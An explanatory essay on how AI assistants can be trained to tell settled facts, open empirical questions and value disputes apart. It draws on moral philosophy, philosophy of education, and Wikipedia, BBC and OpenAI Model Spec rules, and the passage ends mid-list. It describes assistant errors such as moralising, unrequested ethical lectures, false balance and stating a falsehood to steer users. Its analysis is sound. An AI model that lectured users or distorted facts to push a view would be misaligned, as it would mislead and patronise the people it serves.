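# Training AI assistants to tell factual uncertainty from disagreement about values

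## Three kinds of question and the mistakes an assistant can make with them

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are programs that answer questions and carry out requests in ordinary language. Each uses a large language model, a statistical model of text that produces an answer one word, or piece of a word, at a time. People ask these assistants three kinds of question. Some have known answers, some have answers that nobody has found yet, and some depend on what a person cares about, so no discovery would settle them. The assistant answers all three in the same fluent prose, so a reader often cannot tell from the wording which kind of question it was.

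Training an assistant to tell factual uncertainty from disagreement about values, and to show the difference in its answers, draws on an old philosophical distinction between facts and values. We can check statements of fact by observation and reasoning, while statements of value are about what is good, right or worth having. Philosophers disagree about how sharp the distinction is, but a rough version will sort most everyday questions.

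### The kinds of question

A settled question is a factual question on which the evidence is strong enough that informed people no longer reasonably dispute the answer. For example, it is settled that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain than at the beach. A question can be settled even when half a country disagrees about it, because "settled" describes the strength of the evidence.

An open empirical question also has an answer, but the available evidence does not yet settle it. In *Where does AI overstate the evidence on health?*, McNeil (2026) gives "Will magnesium help me sleep?" as one of many everyday health questions that lack the decades of evidence behind vaccines or fluoride.

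The answer to a value question depends on what matters and how much. Two sisters could agree on every figure in a bank statement and still disagree about whether it is better to spend the savings on seeing the world or leave them to one's children.

Mixed questions, which include most policy questions, involve both facts and values. Whether a town should close its high street to cars depends partly on what would happen to the shops and the traffic, which people dispute, and partly on how much quiet is worth compared with convenience.

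A single topic can raise every kind of question. "Does the measles vaccine cause autism?" is settled, and the answer is no. "How many years will protection last from a vaccine that regulators licensed last month?" is open, because nobody has had the vaccine for long enough to tell. "Does a parent's freedom to refuse matter more than the safety of other people's children?" is a value question. "Should schools turn away unvaccinated pupils?" is mixed, because the answer depends on how much the rule would raise vaccination rates and on how to weigh freedom against safety. An assistant that sorted questions by topic and treated everything about vaccines as controversial would hedge (weaken its claims with wording such as "may" or "some argue") on autism just as it did on school rules.

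Sorting questions by vocabulary works little better. *RefusalBench* (2025) tests whether models decline to answer when a supplied passage does not support an answer. One passage states that a data breach exposed personal information, and the expected reply to "Is the data breach good?" is a plain no. "Good" is a value word, but nobody's values are in dispute. Another passage gives only an inflation rate of 5%, and the question is what the government should do. The model should refuse because the question is not factual. It should also refuse to say whether a $35,000 car is expensive when the passage gives no standard of comparison.

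The same "non-factual" label covers a request to predict next quarter's sales from last quarter's $10 million, which seems different because the company will know the answer in a few months. Using one label for both kinds of question does no harm in a test of whether a passage supports an answer. It would do harm in an assistant that had to explain why it could not answer, because a user can wait for the sales figure, but waiting won't settle how much unemployment to accept for lower inflation.

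### Missing knowledge and ambiguous wording

A model may also answer "It's hard to say" for reasons unrelated to the state of the evidence or anyone's values. It may lack a fact that other people have, or the question may have several meanings. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) illustrates ambiguity with "Who won the championship in 2024?", which names neither a sport nor a league, and contrasts it with a well-defined question about some obscure or recent fact. Researchers often call uncertainty from ambiguity aleatoric and uncertainty from missing knowledge epistemic. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) recommends asking the user what an ambiguous question means, and abstaining or consulting an outside source when the model lacks the knowledge.

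This two-way division has no obvious place for open empirical questions or value questions. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) uses "model uncertainty" for questions that have a unique answer in principle but exceed the model's abilities without outside help. The date of a village church fits this definition, and the question about magnesium seems to as well. But the parish records will supply the date, while nobody has yet made the finding that would answer the magnesium question. The paper uses "data uncertainty" for questions that lack a unique objective answer because of ambiguity or missing information. The sisters' question about savings also lacks a unique objective answer, but they could define every term and share every document and still disagree.

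*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) describes a method that attributes a model's uncertainty to a source, such as an ambiguous question or missing knowledge. When the researchers clarified questions that the method had marked as ambiguous, the model's uncertainty fell a great deal. This suggests a way to sort these cases, though the paper did not test the steps after clarification. An assistant could first clarify the question and, if its answers still diverge, look the matter up. If they diverge even then, it could check whether any possible observation would settle the question. If so, the question is open. Otherwise, the answers probably diverge because of values.

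Models have trouble even with the simpler division. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* found that leading models could not reliably tell an underspecified question from one beyond their ability, and that the models that answered more questions correctly were not consistently better at this. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) found that models tended to call a question ambiguous and seldom admitted that they lacked the ability to answer it. A user who is told that a clear question is ambiguous will reword it unnecessarily.

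### The errors

Crossing what a question is with how an assistant answers it gives the possible mistakes.

| The question is | Answered as settled | Answered as open | Answered as a matter of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | Correct | False doubt, including false balance | Fact presented as opinion |
| Open empirical | Open question presented as settled | Correct | Evidence reduced to taste |
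| Value | Value presented as fact | False hope that research will decide | Correct |
| Mixed | Verdict presented as a finding | Values left out | Facts left out |

No cell in the last row is correct, because a good answer to a mixed question separates its parts and treats each according to its kind. The table omits moralising, which means adding a moral judgement to a factual answer or bending the answer to fit one, because an assistant can classify a question correctly and still moralise. Some invented answers illustrate the main errors.

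If someone asks whether a parent's freedom to refuse a vaccine matters more than other children's safety, and the assistant replies, "No. The safety of the community outweighs individual choice," it is presenting a value as a fact. Replying "Yes, bodily freedom comes first" would be the same mistake with the opposite politics. In both cases, the assistant fails to say that a well-informed person could weigh freedom and safety differently.

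The reverse error, treating a factual question as a matter of values, often sounds considerate. An assistant asked whether vaccines cause autism might answer, "This is a deeply personal issue. Some parents believe they do and others disagree, and both perspectives deserve respect." Each clause is defensible by itself, but a worried parent would conclude that the answer depends on one's outlook. If the assistant had added that the studies point both ways, it would also have been guilty of false balance, which means presenting a settled question as if both sides had equal support.

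An assistant might present an open question as settled by answering, "Yes. Magnesium calms the nervous system, so you will fall asleep faster and sleep more deeply." McNeil contends that assistants almost never answer "we don't know" to health questions, and points out that because the exchange is private, nobody else sees the answer and challenges it. McNeil has a stake in the first claim, having founded Metafact in 2018 to help people weigh health evidence, but the point about privacy is true either way.

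One form of moralising is to lecture the user before answering. Suppose a user asks which American states let parents decline school vaccines for non-medical reasons, and the assistant begins, "Before looking into exemptions, please think of the vulnerable children who depend on everyone else." Even if an accurate list follows, the opening assumes a motive, and the user may be a reporter, or the parent of a child with leukaemia who is deciding where to live. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a post about the company's public document on how its models should behave, gives a similar example involving a practical request, a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI classes an answer that starts with ethical questions to consider as a violation. The other form of moralising is harder to spot because it alters the facts. If a user asks whether nicotine is the main cause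 of smokers' lung cancer, answering yes might discourage smoking, but that would be false, because other substances in the smoke do most of that damage.

Simply making an assistant bolder or more cautious will not remove these errors, because reducing one makes another worse. More caution improves the answer about magnesium but worsens the one about autism. More boldness does the opposite, and also makes the assistant more likely to give verdicts on parental freedom. Calibration, the match between how confident a model says it is and how often it is right, helps with part of the problem. For questions that have correct answers, researchers can check whether a model is right nine times in ten when it says it is 90% sure. They can't do this for a claim to be 90% sure that freedom outweighs safety.

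### How developers make an assistant

Developers build an assistant in stages, and it could learn or lose the distinction at each one. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The model supplies George W. Bush's name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3, a model with further training, answers in two sentences.

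Pretraining text includes encyclopaedias, research papers, sermons and quarrels, so it contains many examples of how people write about facts and about values. The training objective does not distinguish between the two, or between true and false claims. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, explains that base models reproduce the patterns of their training data indiscriminately, including misinformation.

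The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, which continues the same prediction exercise on examples of requests with good answers. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, was trained on roughly 13,000 demonstrations by human writers. *From Tokens To Agents* reports that modern systems often use millions of examples, some of them machine-written. Developers can teach the distinction directly at this stage by pairing the autism question with a flat no and the school-rules question with an answer that separates evidence from priorities. But if cautious writers open every answer about vaccines with a remark about controversy, the model will learn to do the same, even when the question is factual.

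The third stage uses people's judgements. Human raters compare answers to the same request and choose the better one, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each answer a single score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Lambert notes that this stage grades whole answers, whereas fine-tuning works word by word, and that it also shows the model what to avoid. Lambert also calls the reward "at best a proxy objective". For facts and values, its weakness is that a comparison records which answer the rater chose but not why. One rater may prefer an answer about school vaccine rules because its figures are right, and another because they like its politics, but the two choices look identical in the data. Developers could separate these reasons by asking raters to judge accuracy and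 slant separately, but the work would be slower and cost more.

Many developers now add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the reward comes from checking an answer, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. This method suits questions with an answer key, which value questions lack. OpenAI similarly says that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in fields with objective criteria for success, but that intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs to make between values.

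Someone therefore has to choose, and developers increasingly write their choices down. OpenAI has its Model Spec, and Anthropic has a document that it calls a constitution. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised the Spec around five core values in October 2026. Developers use such rules more within the other stages of training than as a separate stage. According to Anthropic, Claude uses the constitution to produce training material for later models, including sample conversations, responses that fit the document and rankings of possible responses. A rule about separating fact from opinion can thus shape both the examples a model learns to imitate and the preferences it is trained to satisfy.

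An assistant may still fail to learn the distinction. Anthropic warns readers to expect a gap between the behaviour described in the document and Claude's actual behaviour. OpenAI reports that training can accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts the Model Spec, and that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave wrongly in new situations. A model that had learned to say "people disagree about this" whenever a question mentioned politics would pass many tests of neutrality, but it would also treat settled facts in political questions as disputed.

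A model may also recognise a distinction without expressing it in its answers. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models could often recognise ambiguity when asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, but rarely asked a clarifying question when asked to answer it. They asked even less often when given retrieved documents, whether or not the wording was ambiguous. The paper's explanation is that models learn to hide their awareness of ambiguity when training does not reward them for expressing it. The experiment did not test value questions, but if the same is true of them, a model could label one correctly on request and still answer it as though it were a question of fact. A developer would then need to change what training rewards before trying to teach the model anything new about facts and values.

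## Arguments about where facts end and values begin

The modern argument about facts and values usually starts with the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *Moral Distinctions Not Derived from Reason*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), Hume asks readers to consider a wilful murder and look for the fact that makes it vicious. He says they will find passions, motives, intentions and thoughts, but will find the vice only when they look into themselves and notice their own disapproval. Hume also rejects the idea that vice is a relation between things that reason could detect. He argues that a sapling that overtops and kills its parent oak has the same relation to it as a child who murders a parent, yet nobody blames the sapling.

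Hume ends by complaining that other moral writers move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without acknowledging the change. He argues that "ought" expresses something new, so a writer should explain how it follows from statements that don't contain it. For example, a council can't conclude what it should do from "This policy will eliminate 40 jobs" without a premise about how much jobs matter. A reader can accept this point and still reject Hume's larger claim that morality comes from feeling.

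### Disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude

In *Facts and Values*, the American philosopher Charles Stevenson (1963) applied a similar division to arguments between people. He says that two people disagree in belief when their beliefs can't both be true and neither is content to leave the other's belief alone, as when doctors argue about the cause of an illness. They disagree in attitude when one favours something that the other opposes or favours less, so that both attitudes can't be satisfied, and neither is content to leave the other's attitude alone. Stevenson's example is a pair of friends planning dinner, one of whom wants to eat at a restaurant that the other dislikes.

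People can disagree about what attitudes others hold without having different attitudes themselves. If one person thinks most voters will favour a new tax and another thinks most won't, the two disagree about a fact, and a count of the votes will show who was right. An assistant should therefore treat "How many people in this country think abortion is wrong?" as a factual question, even though it should not treat "Is abortion wrong?" as one.

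Most moral arguments involve disagreement about both facts and values. Stevenson imagines a union and a company arguing over whether workers should earn more. They may disagree about the cost of living or the company's profits, but they also want different things, and what they want determines which facts are relevant and when the argument ends. If the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will call this irrelevant, because it is unlikely to change anyone's attitude to the present wage. If the company agrees to pay more, the argument ends, even if the two sides still disagree about the cost of living.

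Facts can still change attitudes. For example, a child stops wanting to touch a live coal after learning that it burns. But Stevenson thought two people could share every belief, make no logical error and overlook no evidence, and still disagree because of temperament, upbringing or social position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* gives his example of John, who agrees with his mother about the dangers of football but wants to play anyway.

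This suggests testing a dispute by asking whether it would survive agreement on all the facts. If it would, the parties disagree at least partly about values; otherwise they disagree about facts. Nobody can run the test, because nobody has all the facts. Stevenson says that we usually don't know at the start of an argument whether agreement in belief will bring agreement in attitude, but he thought it useful to proceed as if it would, because people then look for the beliefs on which they differ. An assistant could also look for the factual disagreements first, as long as it didn't promise they would be the only ones.

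### A wage rise that may cost jobs

Suppose that a wage rise would give 1,000 workers an extra $1,500 a year each, and that economists expect it to eliminate between 0 and 40 jobs. The total gain is $1.5 million a year. Ruth counts a lost job as a harm of $50,000 a year, and Omar counts it as $30,000. Each supports the rise if the gain is larger than the total harm.

For Ruth, the harm equals the benefit at 30 lost jobs, because 30 × $50,000 = $1.5 million. She supports the rise if fewer jobs are lost and opposes it if more are. Omar would switch at 50 lost jobs, which is outside the forecast. At 40 lost jobs he counts only $1.2 million of harm, so he supports the rise across the whole forecast range.

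Suppose Ruth expects 35 losses and Omar expects 10, so she opposes the rise and he supports it. If a good study puts the number at 20, Ruth changes sides and the dispute is over, although they still value a job differently. If the study finds 35, Omar accepts that he was wrong about the number but still supports the rise. He values the harm at $1.05 million and Ruth values it at $1.75 million, a difference that a more precise study won't resolve.

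The same dispute can be about facts or about values, depending on what the facts are. An assistant can't always tell which in advance, but it can tell Ruth and Omar that they will agree if fewer than 30 jobs are lost and disagree if more are. It can do something similar for a user whose values it doesn't know. Dividing $1.5 million by 40 gives $37,500 per job. Anyone who counts a lost job as less than $37,500 of harm should support the rise whatever the study finds, and anyone who counts it as more needs to know how many jobs would be lost.

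The prices that Ruth and Omar put on a job may also depend on their beliefs about facts. Ruth may have chosen $50,000 because she thinks people who lose these jobs spend a year out of work, while Omar thinks they find another in seven months. Employment records could then bring their figures closer. If they agree on the facts and Ruth still gives more weight to one person's large loss than to many people's small gains, they disagree about values.

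The arithmetic also depends on the value judgment that enough small gains can make up for a large loss. Someone who thinks it wrong to take away one person's livelihood so that others can have $1,500 would reject the calculation if the rise eliminated even one job. An assistant that presented the $1.5 million as the neutral starting point would be taking sides against this person.

### Words that describe and judge

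The test assumes that people can first list the facts and then say what they value. The philosopher Hilary Putnam attacked this assumption in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002). Philosophers call words such as "cruel", "brave" and "rude" thick because they both describe and evaluate. A historian who calls an emperor cruel condemns him, but also tells readers something about how he behaved, and may go on to explain a rebellion by his cruelty.

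One response is to split the word "cruel" into a neutral description, such as "causes great suffering", and a separate expression of disapproval. Putnam argued that nobody can supply a neutral description that matches how the word is used. Surgeons caused terrible suffering before anaesthetics, but that did not make them cruel. Someone who deliberately leads a gifted young person into dissipation, so that their talent is wasted, may be very cruel even if the victim never feels any pain. To know which acts the word covers, we have to understand what is bad about them. Putnam called this the entanglement of fact and value. He accepted distinguishing facts from values for particular purposes, and objected only to the idea that every statement must be one or the other.

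Stevenson had part of an answer, since he thought that moral words convey beliefs as well as feelings, and that people could sort out those beliefs while arguing. Two people who disagree about whether the emperor was cruel can still agree on how many people he executed and on what charges. But they may lack a neutral way to decide which of these facts matter. This is a problem for anyone who wants to apply the test to every sentence, but it matters little in the wage case, where the disputed fact is a number of jobs.

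An assistant that marked every evaluative word as opinion would say that some people consider it cruel to torture children. But in a contested case, the whole disagreement may be about whether such a word applies. If a user asks whether bullfighting is cruel, an assistant can describe the bull's injuries and how long it takes to die. It can then explain that people who accept these facts still disagree about whether tradition or artistry could justify bullfighting, and that calling it cruel implies that neither could.

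### How much evidence is enough

Values also affect the decision to call a question settled. Richard Rudner, another American philosopher, argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis completely certain. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we should want much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

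If wrongly calling the drug safe would be 99 times as bad as wrongly calling it unsafe, it makes sense to call it safe only when the probability that it is safe exceeds 99%. If the two mistakes about the buckles are equally bad, a probability above 50% is enough. Two inspectors who agree on every probability could therefore disagree about what to approve if they differ on how bad each mistake would be.

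The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report the probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Rudner had already answered a version of this proposal, which sounds like good advice for an assistant. He argued that to report a probability of 95% is to accept a claim about the probability, and that the evidence for that claim also has to be strong enough.

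Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, showed in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that researchers make value judgements even when classifying their data. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers, from a study of the chemical dioxin, disagreed about how many showed tumours. Whoever classifies a borderline slide risks unnecessary regulation by calling it malignant and harm to public health by calling it benign. These decisions shape the data that researchers later use to calculate probabilities.

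In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas argued that scientists may use values to help decide how much evidence to demand, but not as a substitute for evidence. For example, a researcher may ask for more tests of a drug because a mistake would kill people, but may not report that the drug is dangerous on the grounds that the manufacturer deserves to lose money. An assistant would break this rule if it falsely told a user that nicotine is the main cause of smokers' lung cancer to discourage smoking.

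Rudner's argument makes little difference to whether vaccines cause autism, because the evidence against a link is strong enough on any sensible view of how bad a mistake would be. It matters more when the evidence is moderate. A user deciding whether to try magnesium for sleep may reasonably act on weaker evidence than a hospital would need before prescribing it to everyone. Because whether there is "enough" evidence depends on the decision, the assistant can say how strong the evidence is and what would go wrong if it were misleading.

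### Value questions that may have true answers

Moral realists think that at least some moral questions have true answers that do not depend on what anyone thinks or feels. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement*, realists can treat a moral dispute as a conflict of beliefs, while non-cognitivists such as Stevenson treat it as a clash of attitudes, such as dislikes or desires. For a realist, one side may still be right and the other wrong even when a dispute survives agreement on all the other facts. Testing whether a dispute survives such agreement would then separate moral questions from other questions, but would not show that moral questions lack answers.

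Slavery is the realist's best example. Most people who say that slaveholders were wrong seem to mean more than that they dislike slavery. They think that the slaveholders made a mistake, and that those who came to oppose slavery learned something. A non-cognitivist can condemn slavery just as strongly, but has to explain what the mistake was.

Hume's main argument is that moral judgements can't come from reason alone, because they move people to act and reason alone never does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies. Some philosophers think that a person could sincerely judge an act wrong and feel no motivation to avoid it, and they point to psychopaths as possible examples. Others think that some beliefs can motivate people without feeling. Moral disagreement doesn't settle whether moral judgements are beliefs either. Björnsson, in *The significance of ethical disagreement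 for theories of ethical thought and talk*, discusses how it causes problems both for theories on which they are beliefs and for theories on which they are not.

An assistant doesn't need to resolve this debate, which Anthropic's constitution leaves open, but it should not take a side by accident. If it says "This is a matter of values, so there is no right answer," it contradicts moral realism and presents a disputed philosophical theory as though it were obvious. It can instead say "The facts alone don't settle this," which is compatible with moral realism.

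"Neither of you is wrong" is also a stronger claim than it seems. Max Kölbel, in *Faultless Disagreement* (2004), defines a faultless disagreement as one in which one person believes something, another believes the opposite, and neither has made a mistake. The easiest examples are matters of taste. In *Disagreement without belief* (Shemmer 2021), one author thinks that mushrooms are delicious and the other thinks they aren't. It seems that one of them must be mistaken, since mushrooms either are delicious or aren't. Kölbel avoids this result by making truth relative to a perspective, so that each person's belief can be true from their own perspective. Stevenson could avoid it by saying that the two have opposed attitudes but no opposed beliefs.

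The two sisters' disagreement about whether to spend their savings on travel or leave them to their children may well be faultless. That is much harder to believe of a disagreement between a slave and a slaveholder about slavery. So an assistant needs some way to decide which value disputes are faultless, and neither Stevenson's test nor Kölbel's definition provides one.

### What to teach as controversial

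Teachers have a similar problem, which philosophers of education have argued about for decades. They call teaching directive when the teacher aims to persuade pupils of a particular answer, and non-directive otherwise. A teacher should presumably be directive about the shape of the earth. The debate is about what makes an issue controversial enough to teach non-directively.

*Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion* (Bertucio, 2016) describes the main proposals for deciding which issues are controversial. Under Charles Bailey's behavioural criterion, an issue is controversial if a number of people disagree about it. This makes controversy easy to detect, but it counts too many issues as controversial. In 2014, a Californian assignment asked 13- and 14-year-olds to consider whether the Holocaust happened or was propaganda. Bailey's criterion would permit this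 assignment because Holocaust deniers exist.

Bertucio reports that Robert Dearden proposed an epistemic criterion, under which an issue is controversial if people can hold opposing views on it without going against reason. Disagreement alone does not make an issue controversial. Michael Hand, the criterion's best-known defender, applies it to moral as well as factual questions. Aldridge's *Reading Task* (2026), a guide to one of Hand's papers, explains that Hand examined three arguments that homosexual acts are wrong and found none of them rationally defensible. He concluded that teachers should encourage pupils to believe that such acts are morally acceptable, even though many people disagree. In Tes' *Some topics are not open to debate*, Hand also objects to guidance that reminds teachers to present opposing views in a balanced way in lessons on racism.

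Others prefer political criteria. One such criterion counts a moral question as controversial if the state's commitment to basic rights and liberties neither supports nor rules out either answer. Hand replies that this is a sensible limit on what the state may force people to do, but a poor guide to what teachers may recommend. For example, the government shouldn't force anyone to eat vegetables, but schools may encourage it. Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy defend a "politically authentic" criterion, on which schools should prepare pupils for actual political debates, even when some of the positions are irrational.

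*When to Teach for Belief* (Tillson, 2017) examines two of Hand's arguments for the epistemic criterion. One is that pupils whose teacher stays neutral when the evidence is decisive will conclude that evidence doesn't decide what to believe. Warnick and Smith answer that pupils who get a maths problem without its solution don't conclude that there is no solution, because they understand that the teacher wants them to find it. This is a fair point about classrooms, but it doesn't help an assistant much. Someone who asks whether vaccines cause autism isn't doing an exercise, and will probably take "people disagree" to mean that nobody knows.

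Hand also argues that a teacher who gets pupils to accept a claim that the evidence leaves undecided must have used something other than reason, and so has indoctrinated them. Tillson disagrees, arguing that evidence can make a belief reasonable without making the opposite belief unreasonable, so a teacher could persuade pupils honestly. He still thinks that teachers shouldn't persuade pupils of such claims, and he defends a narrower version of the criterion, limited to what he calls momentous propositions, where being right matters a great deal. His example is a smoker with lung cancer whose doctor knew that smoking causes cancer but never said so because the patient hadn't asked. An assistant that follows Tillson would be especially careful to state important settled facts plainly, and might volunteer them.

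Warnick and Smith also propose "soft-directive" teaching, in which the teacher endorses a position, gives reasons and encourages pupils to look for mistakes in it. Tillson worries that sustained advocacy will steer pupils whatever the teacher intends. Small signals can also steer them, such as a nod at one pupil's answer and a raised eyebrow at another's. An assistant can steer users in similar ways by giving one side the last word, or by writing "supporters claim" about one argument and "critics point out" about another.

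The most serious objection to the epistemic criterion is that people also disagree about what is reasonable. David Archard, another philosopher of education, argued that sincere and careful people may never agree on which moral reasons are good ones. Hand replied that careful people have reached agreement on important questions in most areas of life. Bertucio is unconvinced, because they have not agreed on abortion, euthanasia or torture. He draws on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who argued that people in modern moral debates start from premises they have no shared way of comparing. If MacIntyre is right, whoever decides that an issue is closed is only stating their own assumptions. The epistemic criterion then turns into the behavioural one, and the majority of educators, or the loudest, decide what is controversial.

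Dearden's account of reason makes this worse. He used "reason" to mean the public knowledge and critical standards that people have developed by a given time. This works well for the far side of the moon, which people could legitimately dispute until they were able to look at it. But as Bertucio points out, it doesn't allow for an age whose prevailing moral reasoning is bad. Dearden admitted that serious people may disagree about whether an issue is controversial. He asked whether voting or experts could settle that, and what the experts would be experts in, but had no answer. Hand still defends the criterion, and in *Revisited* (2026) he surveys the objections to it and replies to one he calls the "value worry".

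### Slavery and abortion

The theories are easier to compare when we ask what an assistant that followed each of them would say about a particular question.

| Approach | "Is slavery wrong?" | "Is abortion wrong?" |
|---|---|---|
| Stevenson's test | Identifies a value question, but doesn't say whether to answer it | The same |
| Moral realism | Yes, if we know that it is | There may be a true answer, but we may not know it |
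| Faultless disagreement | Yes, unless defenders of slavery made no mistake | Perhaps neither side is mistaken |
| Behavioural criterion | Yes today, but both sides in 1800 | Both sides |
| Epistemic criterion | Yes, because no defence of it is reasonable | Both sides, if each has a reasonable case |
| Basic rights and liberties | Yes, because it violates them | Depends on whose rights count |
| Politically authentic criterion | Yes, because it is not a live political debate | Both sides |
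| Soft-directive teaching | Yes, with reasons | A view, with reasons and an invitation to disagree |

Stevenson's test gives the same result for both questions. A slaveholder could have accepted every fact about the whippings, the separated families and the profits and still favoured slavery. Defenders of slavery also believed many falsehoods about the people they enslaved, which an assistant can correct. But correcting them does not guarantee agreement, so whether slavery is wrong remains a value question.

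Before presenting both sides of a question, an assistant needs to know whether both have a reasonable case, which is separate from whether the question concerns facts or values. If it treated every value question as open, it would discuss slavery in the same tone as the sisters' savings. It can plainly say that slavery is wrong, but it would be a mistake to give a plain verdict on whether a parent's freedom outweighs other children's safety. The epistemic criterion explains this difference better than the behavioural one because it doesn't make the answer depend on how many people defend slavery.

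An assistant asked about abortion can begin by answering the factual parts of the question. If a user asks whether abortion causes breast cancer, the answer is no, even though abortion is hotly debated. Whether a particular law would reduce the number of abortions is also an empirical question, and the evidence may be better for some laws than for others. But two people can agree on all the facts of embryonic development and still disagree about when, if ever, an embryo or fetus has a right to life, and about how to weigh that right against a woman's right to decide what happens to her body.

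The basic rights approach doesn't resolve this, because the disagreement is about whose rights count. Soft-directive teaching has a different drawback. A teacher who shares an opinion about abortion influences one class, and the pupils will hear other opinions from other teachers, but an assistant may give the same opinion to millions of people, each in private. Hand's criterion avoids that problem by having the assistant set out both cases, which seems better where each side has serious arguments.

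Some people on each side would object even to that. Someone who believes abortion kills a child may think the question is as settled as the question of slavery, and someone who regards a ban as forced pregnancy may think it equally settled the other way. To both of them, a balanced reply treats an obvious wrong as debatable. Dearden worried about this situation, and none of these theories gives an assistant a neutral way to avoid it. The assistant can at least set out both cases in terms their supporters would accept, and mention that some people on each side consider the question settled.

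## Written rules for separating fact from opinion

Organisations that serve people of every political view have had to write rules about facts and opinions even though philosophers still disagree about the distinction. Wikipedia and the BBC did so long before any AI company, and they faced problems that AI companies now face too. An AI company's rules are good evidence of how it wants its assistant to behave, but poor evidence of how the assistant does behave, because training can fail to instil them.

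### Wikipedia and the BBC

Under Wikipedia's policy on neutral point of view, editors should not state opinions as facts, or facts as opinions. The policy's example of the first mistake is an article stating that genocide is evil. Editors may instead report that a named person has called it evil. Editors can easily make the second mistake while trying to be fair. For example, "According to Smith, the Earth goes round the Sun" presents an established fact as Smith's opinion.

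Where reliable sources disagree, editors give each view space in proportion to its prominence in those sources. Popularity with the general public doesn't count, so a popular belief with no support in reliable sources gets little space. Volunteers who disagree about vaccines can therefore write an article together, because they only need to agree on what the sources report. They argue instead about which sources are reliable, and editors keep a long public list of verdicts on newspapers and websites.

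The BBC's standard is "due impartiality", meaning impartiality that is adequate and appropriate to the subject. Under its guidelines, this usually takes more than balancing one view against its opposite. In 2011 the geneticist Steve Jones reviewed the BBC's science coverage for the BBC Trust, then its governing body. He thought the coverage was generally good, but found false balance: an over-rigid idea of impartiality had still led journalists to give too much attention to marginal opinions, including on climate change.

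The BBC trained its staff in response, but in 2017 a radio interviewer failed to challenge the former chancellor Nigel Lawson when he claimed that average world temperatures had fallen slightly over the previous ten years. The regulator, Ofcom, found that the BBC had broken broadcasting rules. In 2018 Fran Unsworth, the head of news, told staff that they didn't need climate deniers for balance, just as they wouldn't invite someone to deny the score of a finished football match. The guidelines had never required staff to include deniers. Booking a guest from each side is quicker than judging the evidence, and it looks fair to people who haven't judged the evidence themselves.

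### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI published its first Model Spec in May 2024. *Introducing the Model Spec* lists default behaviours that include "Assume an objective point of view", "Express uncertainty" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind". In a worked example of the last default, a user insisted that the Earth is flat, and OpenAI's preferred reply treated this as a matter of opinion by saying that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs. OpenAI later changed the reply so that the assistant mentions the scientific consensus before declining to argue.

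That newer reply appears in the 27 October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which gave different instructions for different kinds of question. On factual questions, the assistant was to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On matters of taste, such as anchovy ice cream, it could simply chat. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it was generally to describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. But it was to state clearly that fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery and genocide, are wrong.

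OpenAI and Wikipedia therefore treat genocide differently, and both approaches are reasonable. People who look up a genocide on Wikipedia want to know what happened. Someone who asks an assistant whether genocide is justified is asking for a judgement, and the reply "Many people have called it evil" would sound like doubt.

Euthanasia is really a mixed question of fact and values, since people also disagree about whether legal safeguards would protect patients from pressure. OpenAI's list had no separate entry for mixed questions, and one of its worked examples, on whether to raise taxes on the wealthy, shows why this matters. The approved answer ends well, by saying that economic effects and society's values both need to be balanced. But earlier it states as fact that higher taxes can raise significant revenue, while attributing the possible harm to investment to "opponents". The revenue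 claim may deserve the firmer wording, but a reader can't tell how good the evidence is for either claim.

Several of OpenAI's examples deal with moralising. If a user asks whether it is all right to celebrate Independence Day, OpenAI approves a friendly yes and rejects a reply that turns to the nation's unfinished work on social justice. OpenAI also rejects excessive neutrality. An assistant asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports should answer yes rather than call the question complex.

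OpenAI also listed ways in which an assistant might steer users, such as emphasising facts selectively, leaving out viewpoints and refusing to discuss controversial topics. OpenAI explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that training models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It still can't avoid moral judgments altogether, since it decided that the assistant should give a moral verdict on slavery but not on euthanasia.

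### How the Spec handles uncertainty

The October 2025 edition's rule of thumb was that the assistant should mention uncertainty whenever it would, or should, affect what the user does. The assistant was to consider how unsure it was and how much harm a wrong answer could cause. This is close to Rudner's advice about drugs and belt buckles.

OpenAI then ranked the possible outcomes, from best to worst:

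1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

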